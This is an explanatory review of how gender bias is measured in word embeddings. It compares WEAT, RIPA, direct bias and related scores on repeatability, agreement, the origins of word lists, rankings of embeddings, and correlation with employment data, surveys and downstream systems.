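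The neighbourhood score did not do well on traits, even though Gonen and Goldberg proposed it to detect bias that does not show up in a word's relation to "he" and "she". Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score on this test as a failure of the rules to detect common stereotypes. It could also mean that news articles do not associate "analytical" with men and "loyal" with women as strongly as a 1974 questionnaire would suggest. The animal words do not have this ambiguity, because a hen is female in any text.

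### The programmer and the homemaker

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the best-known evidence of bias in these vectors, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The standard method starts at "computer programmer", subtracts "man" and adds "woman". In the Google News vectors "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so the two steps nearly cancel and the answer has to be a word close to "computer programmer", such as "homemaker", which has a cosine of 0.50 with it. Likewise, "man is to apple as woman is to" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Across 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, the method returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time, rising to 76% when that word was a plural.

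This is a good reason not to treat an analogy as a measurement, but it does not show that gender played no part. Similarity explains why the answer lies near "computer programmer", but other words lie near it too, and the small difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" helps decide which of them ranks first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the two occupations is noise, but they do not test this.

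### Repeatability across random seeds

Du and colleagues applied tools from psychological measurement to this question. They trained SGNS and GloVe vectors on three collections of text: the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, and a set of Wikipedia articles. For each combination of algorithm and collection, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. This produced 192 embeddings. They scored occupations, adjectives, 10,000 common words and each whole vocabulary, using 23 gender pairs and the same three rules as Zhang and colleagues.

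They measured repeatability with an intraclass correlation (ICC). For each target word, they built a table with one row per gender pair and one column per seed. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in that table that comes from differences between gender pairs, rather than from repeating the measurement with another seed. If the variance between pairs is 9 and the variance between seeds is 1, the ICC is about 0.9.

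Under each rule, most target words and gender pairs had an ICC above 0.6, which Du and colleagues consider acceptable. In SGNS vectors trained on the Wikipedia articles, only one of the 10,000 common words (0.01%) fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Rarer words were less repeatable, and plural gender pairs such as "boys" and "girls" were less repeatable than singular ones.

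With this table, a word's ICC is high when its score changes little between seeds compared with how much it changes between gender pairs. Large disagreement between pairs therefore raises the repeatability estimate. A word that scored almost the same with all 23 pairs could have a low ICC even if its score hardly changed between seeds. The result is best read as evidence that the seed affects scores less than the gender pair does, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found.

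Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, measured how much WEAT effect sizes varied across three training runs on a sample of Wikipedia. For mathematics and arts, the effect sizes ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 in FastText, 1.10 to 1.16 in GloVe and 0.25 to 0.49 in word2vec. Two researchers who each trained one word2vec embedding on the same text could therefore report effects with one nearly twice as large as the other. The sample had only 46 million words, and the word2vec vectors were trained with CBOW rather than SGNS, so the range may not be as wide in Du and colleagues' embeddings.

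Borah and colleagues also found that two runs of word2vec or GloVe shared fewer than 60% of a word's nearest neighbours, even after 30 passes through the text. The neighbourhood score was still as repeatable as WEAT in Du and colleagues' regression, perhaps because swapping one female-leaning neighbour for another leaves the count unchanged.

### Low agreement alongside high correlations

Du and colleagues' most quoted result is that the three rules "fail to agree with one another". They calculated a second form of the ICC, with rules instead of seeds as the columns, and found it "rather low" for most target words and most gender pairs. In the same passage, they report high correlations between the rules' scores for target words: 0.92 between WEAT and RIPA, 0.90 between WEAT and the neighbourhood score, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood score.

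The two findings look contradictory, but this form of the ICC depends on the scale of the scores and a correlation does not. Their formula is equivalent to

ICC = average covariance between rules / average variance of the rules

Adding a constant to all of one rule's scores doesn't change the ICC, but multiplying them by a constant does. If two rules are perfectly correlated but the scores from one are r times as spread out, the ICC is 2r/(1 + r²). In Zhang and colleagues' data, RIPA scores were 4.5 times as spread out as WEAT scores. Even if the two rules were perfectly correlated, the ICC would therefore be 0.42, which is poor under the guideline that Du and colleagues follow, where the cutoff is 0.5.

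The same calculation for all three rules, using Du and colleagues' correlations and Zhang and colleagues' standard deviations, gives an ICC of 0.48. If each rule's scores are first divided by their standard deviation, the ICC is the average correlation, 0.89, which is good under the guideline. The standard deviations come from a different embedding from the correlations, so 0.48 is only an illustration, but it shows that differences in scale alone could turn good agreement into poor agreement.

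Du and colleagues seem not to have put the scores on a common scale. They write that rules that measure bias in a similar way should agree in sign and in "normalised magnitude", but they describe no normalising step in their calculation, and the results make more sense without one. If they had normalised the scores, the ICC for a typical gender pair should have been fairly close to the correlations, unless correlations are much lower for single pairs than for the scores they correlated.

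It also matters that the ICC for a target word compares the rules across 23 gender pairs, while a correlation between scores for target words compares them across words. Suppose "nurse" scores −0.30, −0.32 and −0.34 with three gender pairs under one rule, and −0.34, −0.32 and −0.30 under another. Both rules place "nurse" firmly on the female side, and with "engineer" at +0.30 under both, they would correlate almost perfectly across words. But the ICC for "nurse" is −1, the lowest possible value, because the small differences between pairs run in opposite directions. This cannot be the whole explanation for the low agreement, because agreement was also low for gender pairs, where Du and colleagues compared the rules across target words. The difference in scale between the rules affects both comparisons.

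The result therefore shows that the rules' raw scores are not interchangeable, but it does not establish Du and colleagues' suggestion that the rules "measure very different aspects" of gender bias.

### Why the training method matters so much

Du and colleagues then used regression to find out why the rules agree more about some target words than others. The training method, SGNS or GloVe, explained 43% of the variance in agreement. The training text explained 2.7%, and the properties of the words, including frequency, part of speech and number of meanings, together explained 5.8%.

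The gap is striking, but both methods used their default settings, which differ. GloVe used a window of 15 words on either side and SGNS used 5, and GloVe made three times as many passes through the text. The 43% therefore reflects these settings as well as the methods themselves. Differences in scale may also contribute. RIPA keeps the length of the target word's vector and WEAT does not, so if one method produces longer vectors, the ratio between the two rules' scores changes, and so does the ICC. However, a word's own vector length explained almost none of the variance. Repeating the regression on standardised scores would settle whether scale contributes.

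Repeatability depended on different factors. The training method explained 18% of its variance, and word properties and the scoring rule together explained 33%. Most of that 33% came from the word properties, above all how stable a word's vector was across random seeds. Leaving out the scoring rule lowered the explained variance by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Internal consistency and Cronbach's alpha

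A third check by Du and colleagues seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. They found that scores are "generally consistent" across gender pairs. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions on a test measure the same thing. For n items,

alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1. Here the items are the 23 gender pairs, and each target word is like a person taking the test. Most alpha values were at least 0.7, the usual minimum.

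But alpha rises with the number of items. If n items have equal variance and an average correlation of r with one another, alpha equals nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With 23 gender pairs, an average correlation of just 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. The ten pairs that often disagreed in Zhang and colleagues' study would easily exceed 0.7. For normally distributed scores centred on zero, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, and ten pairs with that correlation have an alpha of 0.95.

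Both studies can be right, because one gender pair is an unreliable guide to a word's lean and the average of many pairs is much steadier. This supports averaging over pairs, which WEAT does by design and RIPA allows. It also counts against using RIPA with a single pair, which has been recommended because the result is easier to interpret.

Du and colleagues also calculated alpha for the word lists in the WEAT tests, such as the eight mathematics words. Here each word is an item and each gender pair is an observation. A high alpha means that the words' scores rise and fall together from one gender pair to the next. The words can still lean in opposite directions, because adding a constant to one word's scores does not change alpha. For example, alpha could be close to 1 even if "algebra" leaned male and "addition" leaned female with every pair.

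Most lists reached an alpha of 0.7, but results depended on the text. The mathematics list was consistent in AskScience with every rule and training method, but in AskHistorians its alpha was low and varied widely. Words like "numbers" and "addition" presumably have less to do with mathematics in a forum about history. A list that works in one body of text may therefore measure something else in another, which matters when comparing periods or genres.

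### Where the word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) traced the origins of 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias measurement. The lists cover many concepts, including race, social class and religion, though Du and colleagues describe them as 178 gender pairs. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences.

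One study tested whether the choice of word list matters, using the example of a scholar who wants to know if book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. It measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words, in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels and of history and biography. The lists gave similar results for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so some showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none.

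Some of that variation reflects real differences between the lists rather than measurement error. One of the six lists consists of occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "housekeeper", and another includes "nun", "witch" and "businesswoman". A list of pronouns and family words represents women in general much better than either. Still, published papers presented all six as lists of female words, so a scholar who reused one would have had little warning of these differences.

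Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the ten standard gender pairs, so that "herself" might be paired with "man" and "woman" with "his". In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the original pairs had one dominant principal component, and the shuffled pairs did not. Pairing therefore matters for direct bias and RIPA when they use a principal component, but not for WEAT, which ignores pairing. For words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a component that explained more of the variance than the original pairing did, so a dominant component does not prove that a direction represents the intended concept.

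A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022, *[Re] Badder Seeds*) independently repeated the work and reproduced most of the findings. They had to write all the code themselves because the original was not public. With shuffled gender pairs, "she" and "his" ended up next to each other at the same end of the supposed gender direction. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that the principal component explains less variance when two lists are more similar in meaning, with a correlation of −0.67 in Wikipedia articles. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same tendency there and in the newspaper articles, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed.

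Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing any list with alternatives before relying on it, and publishing every word with the reason for including it. They saw the need for publication in their own search, where some lists existed only in code, sources for the same project sometimes contradicted each other, and they could not find the complete list for one paper.

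## How the choice of rule changes the ranking of embeddings

Researchers have to compare bias scores across embeddings to pick the least biased one or to check whether debiasing has worked. Schröder and colleagues propose two requirements that scores should meet to be used for such comparisons. WEAT, direct bias and RIPA each fail at least one of them, and published rankings of embeddings change depending on which rule is used.

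### Two requirements for comparing embeddings

The first requirement, magnitude-comparability, is that the highest and lowest scores target words can reach do not depend on where an embedding places its gender words. Otherwise, a score of 0.2 could be close to the maximum in one embedding and far below it in another.

The second requirement, unbiased-trustworthiness, is that a score should be zero only if every target word has the same average cosine similarity with the male words as with the female words. One biased word should move the score away from zero, even if another word is equally biased in the opposite direction.

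The WEAT word score fails the first requirement. Suppose "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1) in one embedding, and they are closer together in another, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A target word at (1, −1) points exactly from "she" to "he" in both, so it leans male as strongly as any word can. Yet its score is 1.41 in the first embedding and 0.28 in the second. The word score meets the second requirement, because it is zero exactly when the two average cosines are equal.

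Schröder and colleagues used 25 gender pairs to measure how much the largest possible WEAT word score varies between ten language models, and report values from 0.198 to 5.206. The top value cannot be correct, because this maximum is the distance between two averages of unit vectors, which cannot exceed 2. The researchers may have left the vectors at their original lengths, in which case the figures do not show how far WEAT's range varies. In the static Google News vectors, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so no word score based on that pair alone can exceed 0.68.

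The WEAT effect size has the opposite problem. Its range is fixed, but it can be zero even when words are biased. Suppose each of the two groups of target words has one word that scores 0.2 and one that scores 0. Both groups average 0.1, so the effect size is zero, although two of the four words lean male.

A fixed range is also a weak guarantee, which Schröder and colleagues call only a necessary condition. The effect size doesn't change when all word scores shrink by the same factor, so it can reach its maximum even when the associations are very weak. It can also fall when bias grows. With word scores of 0.10 and 0.08 in one group and 0.02 and 0.00 in the other, the effect size is 1.94. If the score of the most male word rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the effect size drops to 1.42, because the outlier increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the difference between the groups.

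The 2021 draft by Schröder and colleagues gives a more extreme example from BERT, with an effect size of 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". Replacing "sociologist" with "nurse", which leans more female, supposedly lowers it to −0.09. This can't be right either, because the effect size is at least 1.15, or 1.00 with the sample standard deviation, whenever both words in one group score above both words in the other. Substituting a more strongly gendered word can lower the effect size, but by less than this example suggests.

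Direct bias meets the first requirement, since it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. It fails the second because the principal component can miss the direction that the gender pairs share. The SAME score, which uses the average difference instead, meets both.

Schröder and colleagues tested the practical difference in their 2021 draft by fine-tuning BERT 330 times on sentences that paired occupations with male and female pronouns in known proportions. On average, the WEAT word score and SAME each explained about 40% of the variation in those proportions, and direct bias about 10%. They attribute the gap to the principal component that direct bias uses as its gender direction. In models where direct bias did much worse than SAME, this component was 17.6 degrees from the average difference, compared with 10.9 degrees where the two scores did about equally well. However, direct bias also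 ignores whether a word leans male or female, so they had to compare it with the distance from an even split, which could by itself lower the correlation.

### RIPA and the two requirements

Schröder and colleagues do not apply their requirements to RIPA, so the following is a new analysis and not a published result.

The RIPA of a target word with vector w lies between −|w| and |w|, whichever gender words define the direction. This meets the first requirement as worded but not its purpose, because nothing fixes the overall scale of an embedding. If we double every word vector in an SGNS embedding and halve every context vector, their inner products stay the same, so the embedding fits the word counts exactly as well as before, but every RIPA score doubles. In the formula that links RIPA to word counts, the doubling appears as a fall in λ, the ratio of context vectors to word vectors, to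 a quarter of its original value.

Two embeddings can therefore represent the same text equally well and still have very different RIPA scores. Dividing every score by the embedding's average vector length would remove the arbitrary scale and keep the differences in length between words. Dividing each score by the target word's own length would also remove the scale, but it would turn RIPA into a cosine and lose the link to word counts.

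Whether RIPA meets the second requirement depends on what "unbiased" means. It fails under Schröder and colleagues' definition, because a word can have a RIPA of zero without having equal cosines with the two gender words. With a single gender pair, RIPA is zero for any word at right angles to the difference between the gender words' vectors. Such a word has equal cosines with both gender words only if their vectors are equally long or it is at right angles to both. In the earlier example, with "he" at (4, 3) and "she" at (0, 3), a word at (0, 1) had a RIPA of zero but a WEAT word score of −0.40.

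But the WEAT word score is built on that same definition of neutrality, so it must pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues define neutrality by comparing entries in the table behind the embedding instead of cosines. Under their definition and the assumptions of their theorem, RIPA with one word pair passes and the WEAT word score fails.

| Score | Range independent of the gender vectors | Zero only if no word is biased (cosine definition) |
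|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| Direct bias | Yes | No, if it uses a principal component |
| SAME | Yes | Yes |
| RIPA, one pair | Yes, but it depends on the embedding's scale | Only if the gender vectors are equally long |
| RIPA, principal component | Yes, but it depends on the embedding's scale | No |

These differences can reverse a ranking. The next table compares two invented embeddings. Within each embedding, the vectors for "he" and "she" have the same length, and the target words' vectors all have the same length as each other.

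| Quantity | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between "he" and "she" as unit vectors | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Length of each target word's vector | 2 | 4 |
| Direct bias | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average absolute WEAT word score | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average absolute RIPA | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Embedding A is more biased by direct bias, while B is more biased by the WEAT word score and RIPA. The WEAT word score is higher in B only because B's gender words are further apart. RIPA is higher in B only because B's vectors are longer. Halving the length of all B's vectors would reduce its RIPA to 0.20 and reverse the RIPA ranking without changing any angles.

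### Seven embeddings ranked by four measures

In the paper that introduced the WEFE software package, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) ranked seven pre-trained embeddings from least to most biased using four measures: the WEAT test statistic, its effect size, relative norm distance (RND) and relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). They did not use direct bias or RIPA.

Unlike the other measures, RNSB trains a classifier to separate two lists of words, originally positive and negative ones, and then applies it to the words for each social group. RNSB is zero if the classifier assigns the same probability to all of the group words, and it increases as the probabilities become more unequal.

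The gender ranking uses seven queries, each combining a male and a female list with two other lists, such as mathematics and arts. As in the career and family test, WEAT here scores the gender words, so the denominator of the effect size is the spread of their scores. The table shows each embedding's rank, where 1 is the least biased, with its average absolute score in brackets.

| Embedding | WEAT statistic | WEAT effect size | RND | RNSB |
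|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec Google News, hard-debiased | 1 (0.16) | 1 (0.08) | 1 (0.00) | 3 (0.03) |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 2 (0.37) | 2 (0.20) | 2 (0.01) | 1 (0.02) |
| GloVe Twitter | 3 (0.50) | 3 (0.41) | 5 (0.13) | 5 (0.23) |
| GloVe Wikipedia | 4 (0.66) | 7 (0.84) | 6 (0.18) | 6 (0.29) |
| FastText Wikipedia and news | 5 (0.71) | 4 (0.47) | 3 (0.02) | 2 (0.02) |
| LexVec Common Crawl | 6 (0.79) | 5 (0.71) | 7 (0.33) | 7 (0.32) |
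| word2vec Google News | 7 (0.90) | 6 (0.82) | 4 (0.08) | 4 (0.14) |

Word2vec Google News is the most biased embedding by the WEAT statistic but comes fourth by RND. GloVe Twitter moves the other way, from third to fifth, so which of the two is more biased depends on the measure. GloVe Wikipedia is fourth by the WEAT statistic and last by the effect size, although both measures are calculated from the same cosines.

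Badilla and colleagues describe the correlations between the four gender rankings as high. The ranks in the table give these values:

| | WEAT effect size | RND | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT statistic | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| WEAT effect size | | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| RND | | | 0.89 |

All six correlations are positive, but each is based on only seven embeddings. Two unrelated rankings of seven items have a correlation of at least 0.79 in absolute value about 5% of the time, so only the two highest correlations are hard to attribute to chance.

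In 13 of the 21 pairs of embeddings, all four measures agree on which is more biased. Four unrelated rankings would agree on about three pairs by chance. The measures agree mostly where the differences are large. By every measure, ConceptNet and the debiased word2vec vectors are less biased than both GloVe embeddings, LexVec and the original word2vec vectors, but the order among those last four is much less certain.

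Badilla and colleagues also ranked the embeddings by quality, using standard tests of word similarity and analogy, and found no clear relation between quality and bias. ConceptNet and FastText ranked well for both quality and low bias. Removing gender bias from the word2vec vectors moved them from third to fifth place in quality.

### Which swaps come from scale and which from the queries

The difference between the two WEAT rankings must come from the standard deviation, not vector length, because both measures use cosines and the same queries. Dividing an embedding's WEAT statistic by its effect size gives a rough measure of how much the gender words' scores vary, which is 0.79 for GloVe Wikipedia and 1.10 for Google News. The gap between male and female words is smaller in GloVe Wikipedia, but dividing it by the smaller spread gives a slightly larger effect size. All three pairs of embeddings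 on which the two WEAT measures disagree involve GloVe Wikipedia.

The effect sizes of GloVe Wikipedia and Google News differ by 0.02, which is within the range of differences between software packages. WEFE's documentation reports one test on the same words and vectors in two packages, with results of 0.451 in WEFE and 0.436 in EmbeddingBiasScores. WEFE uses the population standard deviation, and the ratio of the two results is exactly what we would expect if EmbeddingBiasScores uses the sample standard deviation.

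The swap between Google News and GloVe Twitter has two possible explanations. One is that the two metrics take different queries. WEAT contrasts two lists of words, such as mathematics and arts, but RND takes only one list at a time, so Badilla and colleagues split each query in two. Suppose mathematics words lean male by 0.05 in one embedding, and arts words lean female by 0.05. The contrast is 0.10, and the average absolute lean is 0.05. In another embedding, both lists lean male, mathematics by 0.10 and arts by 0.08. The contrast is only 0.02, but the average absolute lean is 0.09. The first embedding is therefore more biased by WEAT's method and the second by RND's, even if both metrics use cosines.

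The other possible explanation is a difference in vector length. RND is a difference between two distances, so doubling the length of every vector doubles RND but leaves WEAT unchanged. RND is 0.13 for GloVe Twitter and 0.08 for Google News. If GloVe Twitter's vectors are typically about 1.6 times as long, that alone could account for the swap in ranking.

Badilla and colleagues also ranked the seven embeddings by ethnic and religious bias, and their results suggest that scale matters a great deal. RND puts the embeddings in the same order for ethnicity as for gender, and in almost the same order for religion (a rank correlation of 0.96). For the WEAT statistic, the corresponding correlations are 0.07 and −0.21. If the RND rankings agreed because an embedding that absorbs one stereotype tends to absorb others, the WEAT rankings should agree too.

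The debiased word2vec vectors show this more clearly. Removing gender bias should have little effect on ethnic bias, and the WEAT statistic for ethnicity hardly changes, from 0.53 in the original vectors to 0.52. But RND for ethnicity falls from 0.15 to 0.03. For religion, WEAT goes from 1.04 to 1.05, while RND falls from 0.20 to 0.03. RND probably falls because hard debiasing also rescales the vectors to length one. If so, part of the fall in RND for gender, from 0.08 to 0.00, must also come from rescaling. The fall in the WEAT statistic for gender, from 0.90 to 0.16, can't come from rescaling.

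RNSB may share RND's sensitivity to vector length. It ranks the four most biased embeddings in the same order as RND, although the two formulas have little in common. WEFE uses scikit-learn, whose standard classifier penalizes large weights, so longer vectors tend to produce more extreme probabilities. Repeating the study with unit vectors would show how much of the ranking depends on length. WEFE publishes the code for the original study and can rescale the vectors before measuring bias.

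### Later rankings

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021) used WEFE to compare ready-made English and Hindi embeddings with those that a translation system had learned. They replaced the effect size with the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which ranks the target words by similarity to the average male vector and to the average female vector, then correlates the two rankings. A high ECT means low bias.

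| Embedding | WEAT | RND | RNSB | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, word2vec Google News | 0.638 | 0.107 | 0.017 | 0.744 |
| English, translation system | 0.327 | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.541 |
| Hindi, ready-made | 0.273 | 0.169 | 0.021 | 0.845 |
| Hindi, translation system | 0.182 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.299 |

In both languages, the ready-made embedding scores as more biased on WEAT and RND, and less biased on RNSB and ECT. Across all four embeddings, WEAT and RNSB give exactly opposite rankings, as do RND and ECT. The English and Hindi word lists differ, so comparisons between the languages mean little, but the reversals within each language remain. ECT can easily disagree with RND because ECT depends only on the order of the target words. If every target word is closer to the male average than to the female average by the same amount, the ECT score is still perfect.

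In *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Sesari, Hort and Sarro (2022) scored 15 embeddings with WEAT, direct bias, ECT and an analogy test called SemBias. FastText was the least biased in 8 of 12 cases. They also conclude that "small vector lengths lead to a higher bias", where "length" probably means the number of dimensions.

Chance alone would produce some of that pattern for direct bias, because the average absolute cosine of two random directions rises from about 0.046 in 300 dimensions to 0.08 in 100 and 0.11 in 50. An embedding with fewer dimensions therefore tends to have a higher direct bias even if it contains no gender information. Direct bias meets Schröder and colleagues' first requirement whatever the number of dimensions, so meeting it doesn't rule out this problem. A fairer comparison would use embeddings with the same number of dimensions,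 or subtract the direct bias measured with random directions in each embedding.

Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also used both WEAT and direct bias in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. They tested six embeddings before and after hard debiasing, with all vectors rescaled to length one. To their surprise, WEAT gave no significant evidence that the embeddings linked men with work and women with home and family. Direct bias did pick out plausible words, such as "colonel" at the male end of one embedding and "ballerina" at the female end. In other cases, the words with the highest direct bias seemed unrelated to the characteristic being measured, perhaps because the direction was poor. The researchers recommend using several measures together, since none captures bias fully.

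Kresin and colleagues measured direct bias and WEAT in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, but their normalised scale rules out a ranking.

No published ranking of embeddings seems to include RIPA. The software may be part of the reason, since comparing WEAT, direct bias and RIPA means combining packages or writing new code. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *WEFE*, list RIPA among their package's measures, but not direct bias. They explain that the package accepts only measures that take word lists as input. *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020), which describes a rival package, lists direct bias and WEAT but not RIPA.

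George and colleagues come closest to ranking embeddings by RIPA. They compared ordinary embeddings with two kinds of debiased ones, scoring each word in the WEAT gender tests. Their own debiasing method consistently reduced the scores and rarely strengthened a word's gender association. But a lower RIPA can mean either that a word has moved away from the gender direction or that its vector has become shorter. Reporting cosines alongside the RIPA scores would distinguish the two.

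## Whether the scores predict anything outside the embedding

Two scoring rules can agree closely and still differ widely in accuracy. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between WEAT and RIPA scores. If the WEAT scores had a correlation of 0.7 with an outside standard, such as a survey, RIPA's correlation with that standard could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92. Choosing between the rules therefore takes evidence from outside the embedding. Researchers have compared the scores with employment figures and surveys, the behaviour of language systems, and their own beliefs about the training text.

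### Women's share of each occupation

Garg and colleagues compared the relative norm distance (RND) of occupations in the Google News vectors with the share of women among US workers in each occupation in 2015. The fit had an r² of 0.499 (a correlation of 0.71), so employment accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The regression line passes close to the origin, so an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would score only about 0.002 to 0.021 towards male.

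Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century from 1910. The fit was weaker, with r² as low as 0.123. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words, which they interpret as an additional bias against women. But the choice of word lists also affects RND's neutral point, so it could explain some of this closeness.

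The relation between score and employment was similar from decade to decade. A single regression for all decades explained 23.6% of the variation, and allowing for differences between decades raised this only to 29.8%. A given score therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. This is evidence that the embeddings share a scale, which could not be shown by a correlation within one embedding. The evidence is limited to embeddings trained with the same method.

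The WEAT word score would have predicted employment about as well as RND. Garg and colleagues rescaled all vectors to length one, and the distance and cosine versions of their score correlated at 0.998 for occupations in the Google News vectors. With unit vectors, the cosine version is the WEAT word score, so its r² with employment should lie between about 0.44 and 0.56. Garg and colleagues did not test RIPA, and their rescaling removed the differences in vector length that distinguish it.

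People's beliefs about an occupation can differ from the facts about who works in it, so a perfect fit with employment would not be ideal for a measure of stereotypes. Garg and colleagues compared embedding scores with employment and with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes, collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues, for 44 occupations. The scores fitted the ratings better than employment, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. In an earlier draft, they put the ratings and employment in the same regression, and only the ratings remained significant. The scores seem to reflect what people think about an occupation more than who does the job.

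Embedding scores may also work better for occupations than for other words. For 230 adjectives that people had rated as typical of men or women in 1977 and 1990, r² between the ratings and the embedding scores was as low as 0.095.

### Surveys of beliefs about people

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) tested five scoring methods, including one from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced RIPA. Joseph and Morgan asked 247 people to rate words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "senator" and "thug", on seventeen scales, including one from "always male" to "always female". They then scored the same words in twelve public embeddings and correlated the scores with the average ratings.

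The scoring method made little difference. Even the approach of Ethayarajh and colleagues brought only "marginal gains". The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35. Scale mattered most, with gender measured well and race poorly. For gender, using the survey's own labels instead of the usual gender words lowered the correlation by about 0.5. Those labels were presumably "male" and "female", the pair that also did worst on stereotypes in Bolukbasi and colleagues' test.

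Twelve of the 57 words in the survey are gendered by definition, including "father", "sister" and "lady". Any reasonable rule should put these words at the extremes, so they raise the correlation without showing that a rule can detect stereotypes. They may also explain why, in the hard-debiased Google News vectors, the correlation between gender scores and ratings was 0.05 for Bolukbasi and colleagues' words but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's. Hard debiasing is supposed to leave "father" and "sister" gendered, so some correlation should remain. Joseph and Morgan instead take the difference as a warning that debiasing looks less successful when researchers test it on different words.

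The finding about scoring methods doesn't depend on those twelve words. Results were largely consistent across four sets of survey data, including gender ratings for 287 occupations. Zhang and colleagues also included RIPA in their tests on animal names and personality traits, and found no clear advantage over WEAT.

### Bias in systems built on the embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested on two tasks whether an embedding with a lower bias score, as measured by WEAT effect size, leads to a fairer system.

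The first task was coreference resolution in English, working out who a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test set contains sentences in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" is overwhelmed with clients, along with versions that use "she". A system's bias is how much better it does when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Here, bias is the difference in precision and recall between tweets that target different groups, such as men and women. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech, and recall is the share of hate speech that the system flags.

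To get embeddings with different amounts of bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and FastText vectors and altered them in two ways:

- Before training, they deleted up to 5% of the text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces bias, and deleting sentences that go against the stereotype increases it.
- After training, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to pull chosen words together and push others apart. Moving "she" away from "housekeeper" reduces bias, and moving it closer increases it.

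They avoided removing a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves words with much the same neighbours. For each version of an embedding, they calculated its WEAT score, trained a system on the vectors and measured the system's bias. They trained hundreds of models in total.

WEAT scores had no consistent relation to bias in the systems that used the embeddings. For coreference, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec and absent with FastText. For hate speech in English, there was no overall correlation, but for recall the correlation was positive among embeddings altered with Attract-Repel and negative among those trained on reduced text. For gender bias in Spanish, no correlation was positive, and one was moderately negative.

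Changing the embedding method could even reverse the direction of the system's bias. Before any alteration, the English hate speech detector was 10 points more precise for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women when built on FastText, but 4 points less precise when built on word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, although they consider it useful for describing bias in text. They did not test RIPA but suggest testing it in a similar study.

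### Matching the words to the task

The WEAT lists in that study were about careers, mathematics, science and the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that this mismatch had hidden a real relation. They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the tasks themselves. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful or harmless tweets and of tweets about men or women.

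The researchers generated 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as the earlier study had. The table shows rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the system's gap in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The ranges cover the three standard WEAT gender tests.

| Task | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | FastText, matched lists | FastText, standard lists |
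|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, no grammatical clues | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| WinoBias, with grammatical clues | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, men and women | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

Matching the lists changed the correlation from almost none to very strong for coreference but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao also tested relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB), the score based on a classifier. With matched lists, its correlations with WinoBias were moderate, from 0.56 to 0.67. They did not test direct bias or RIPA.

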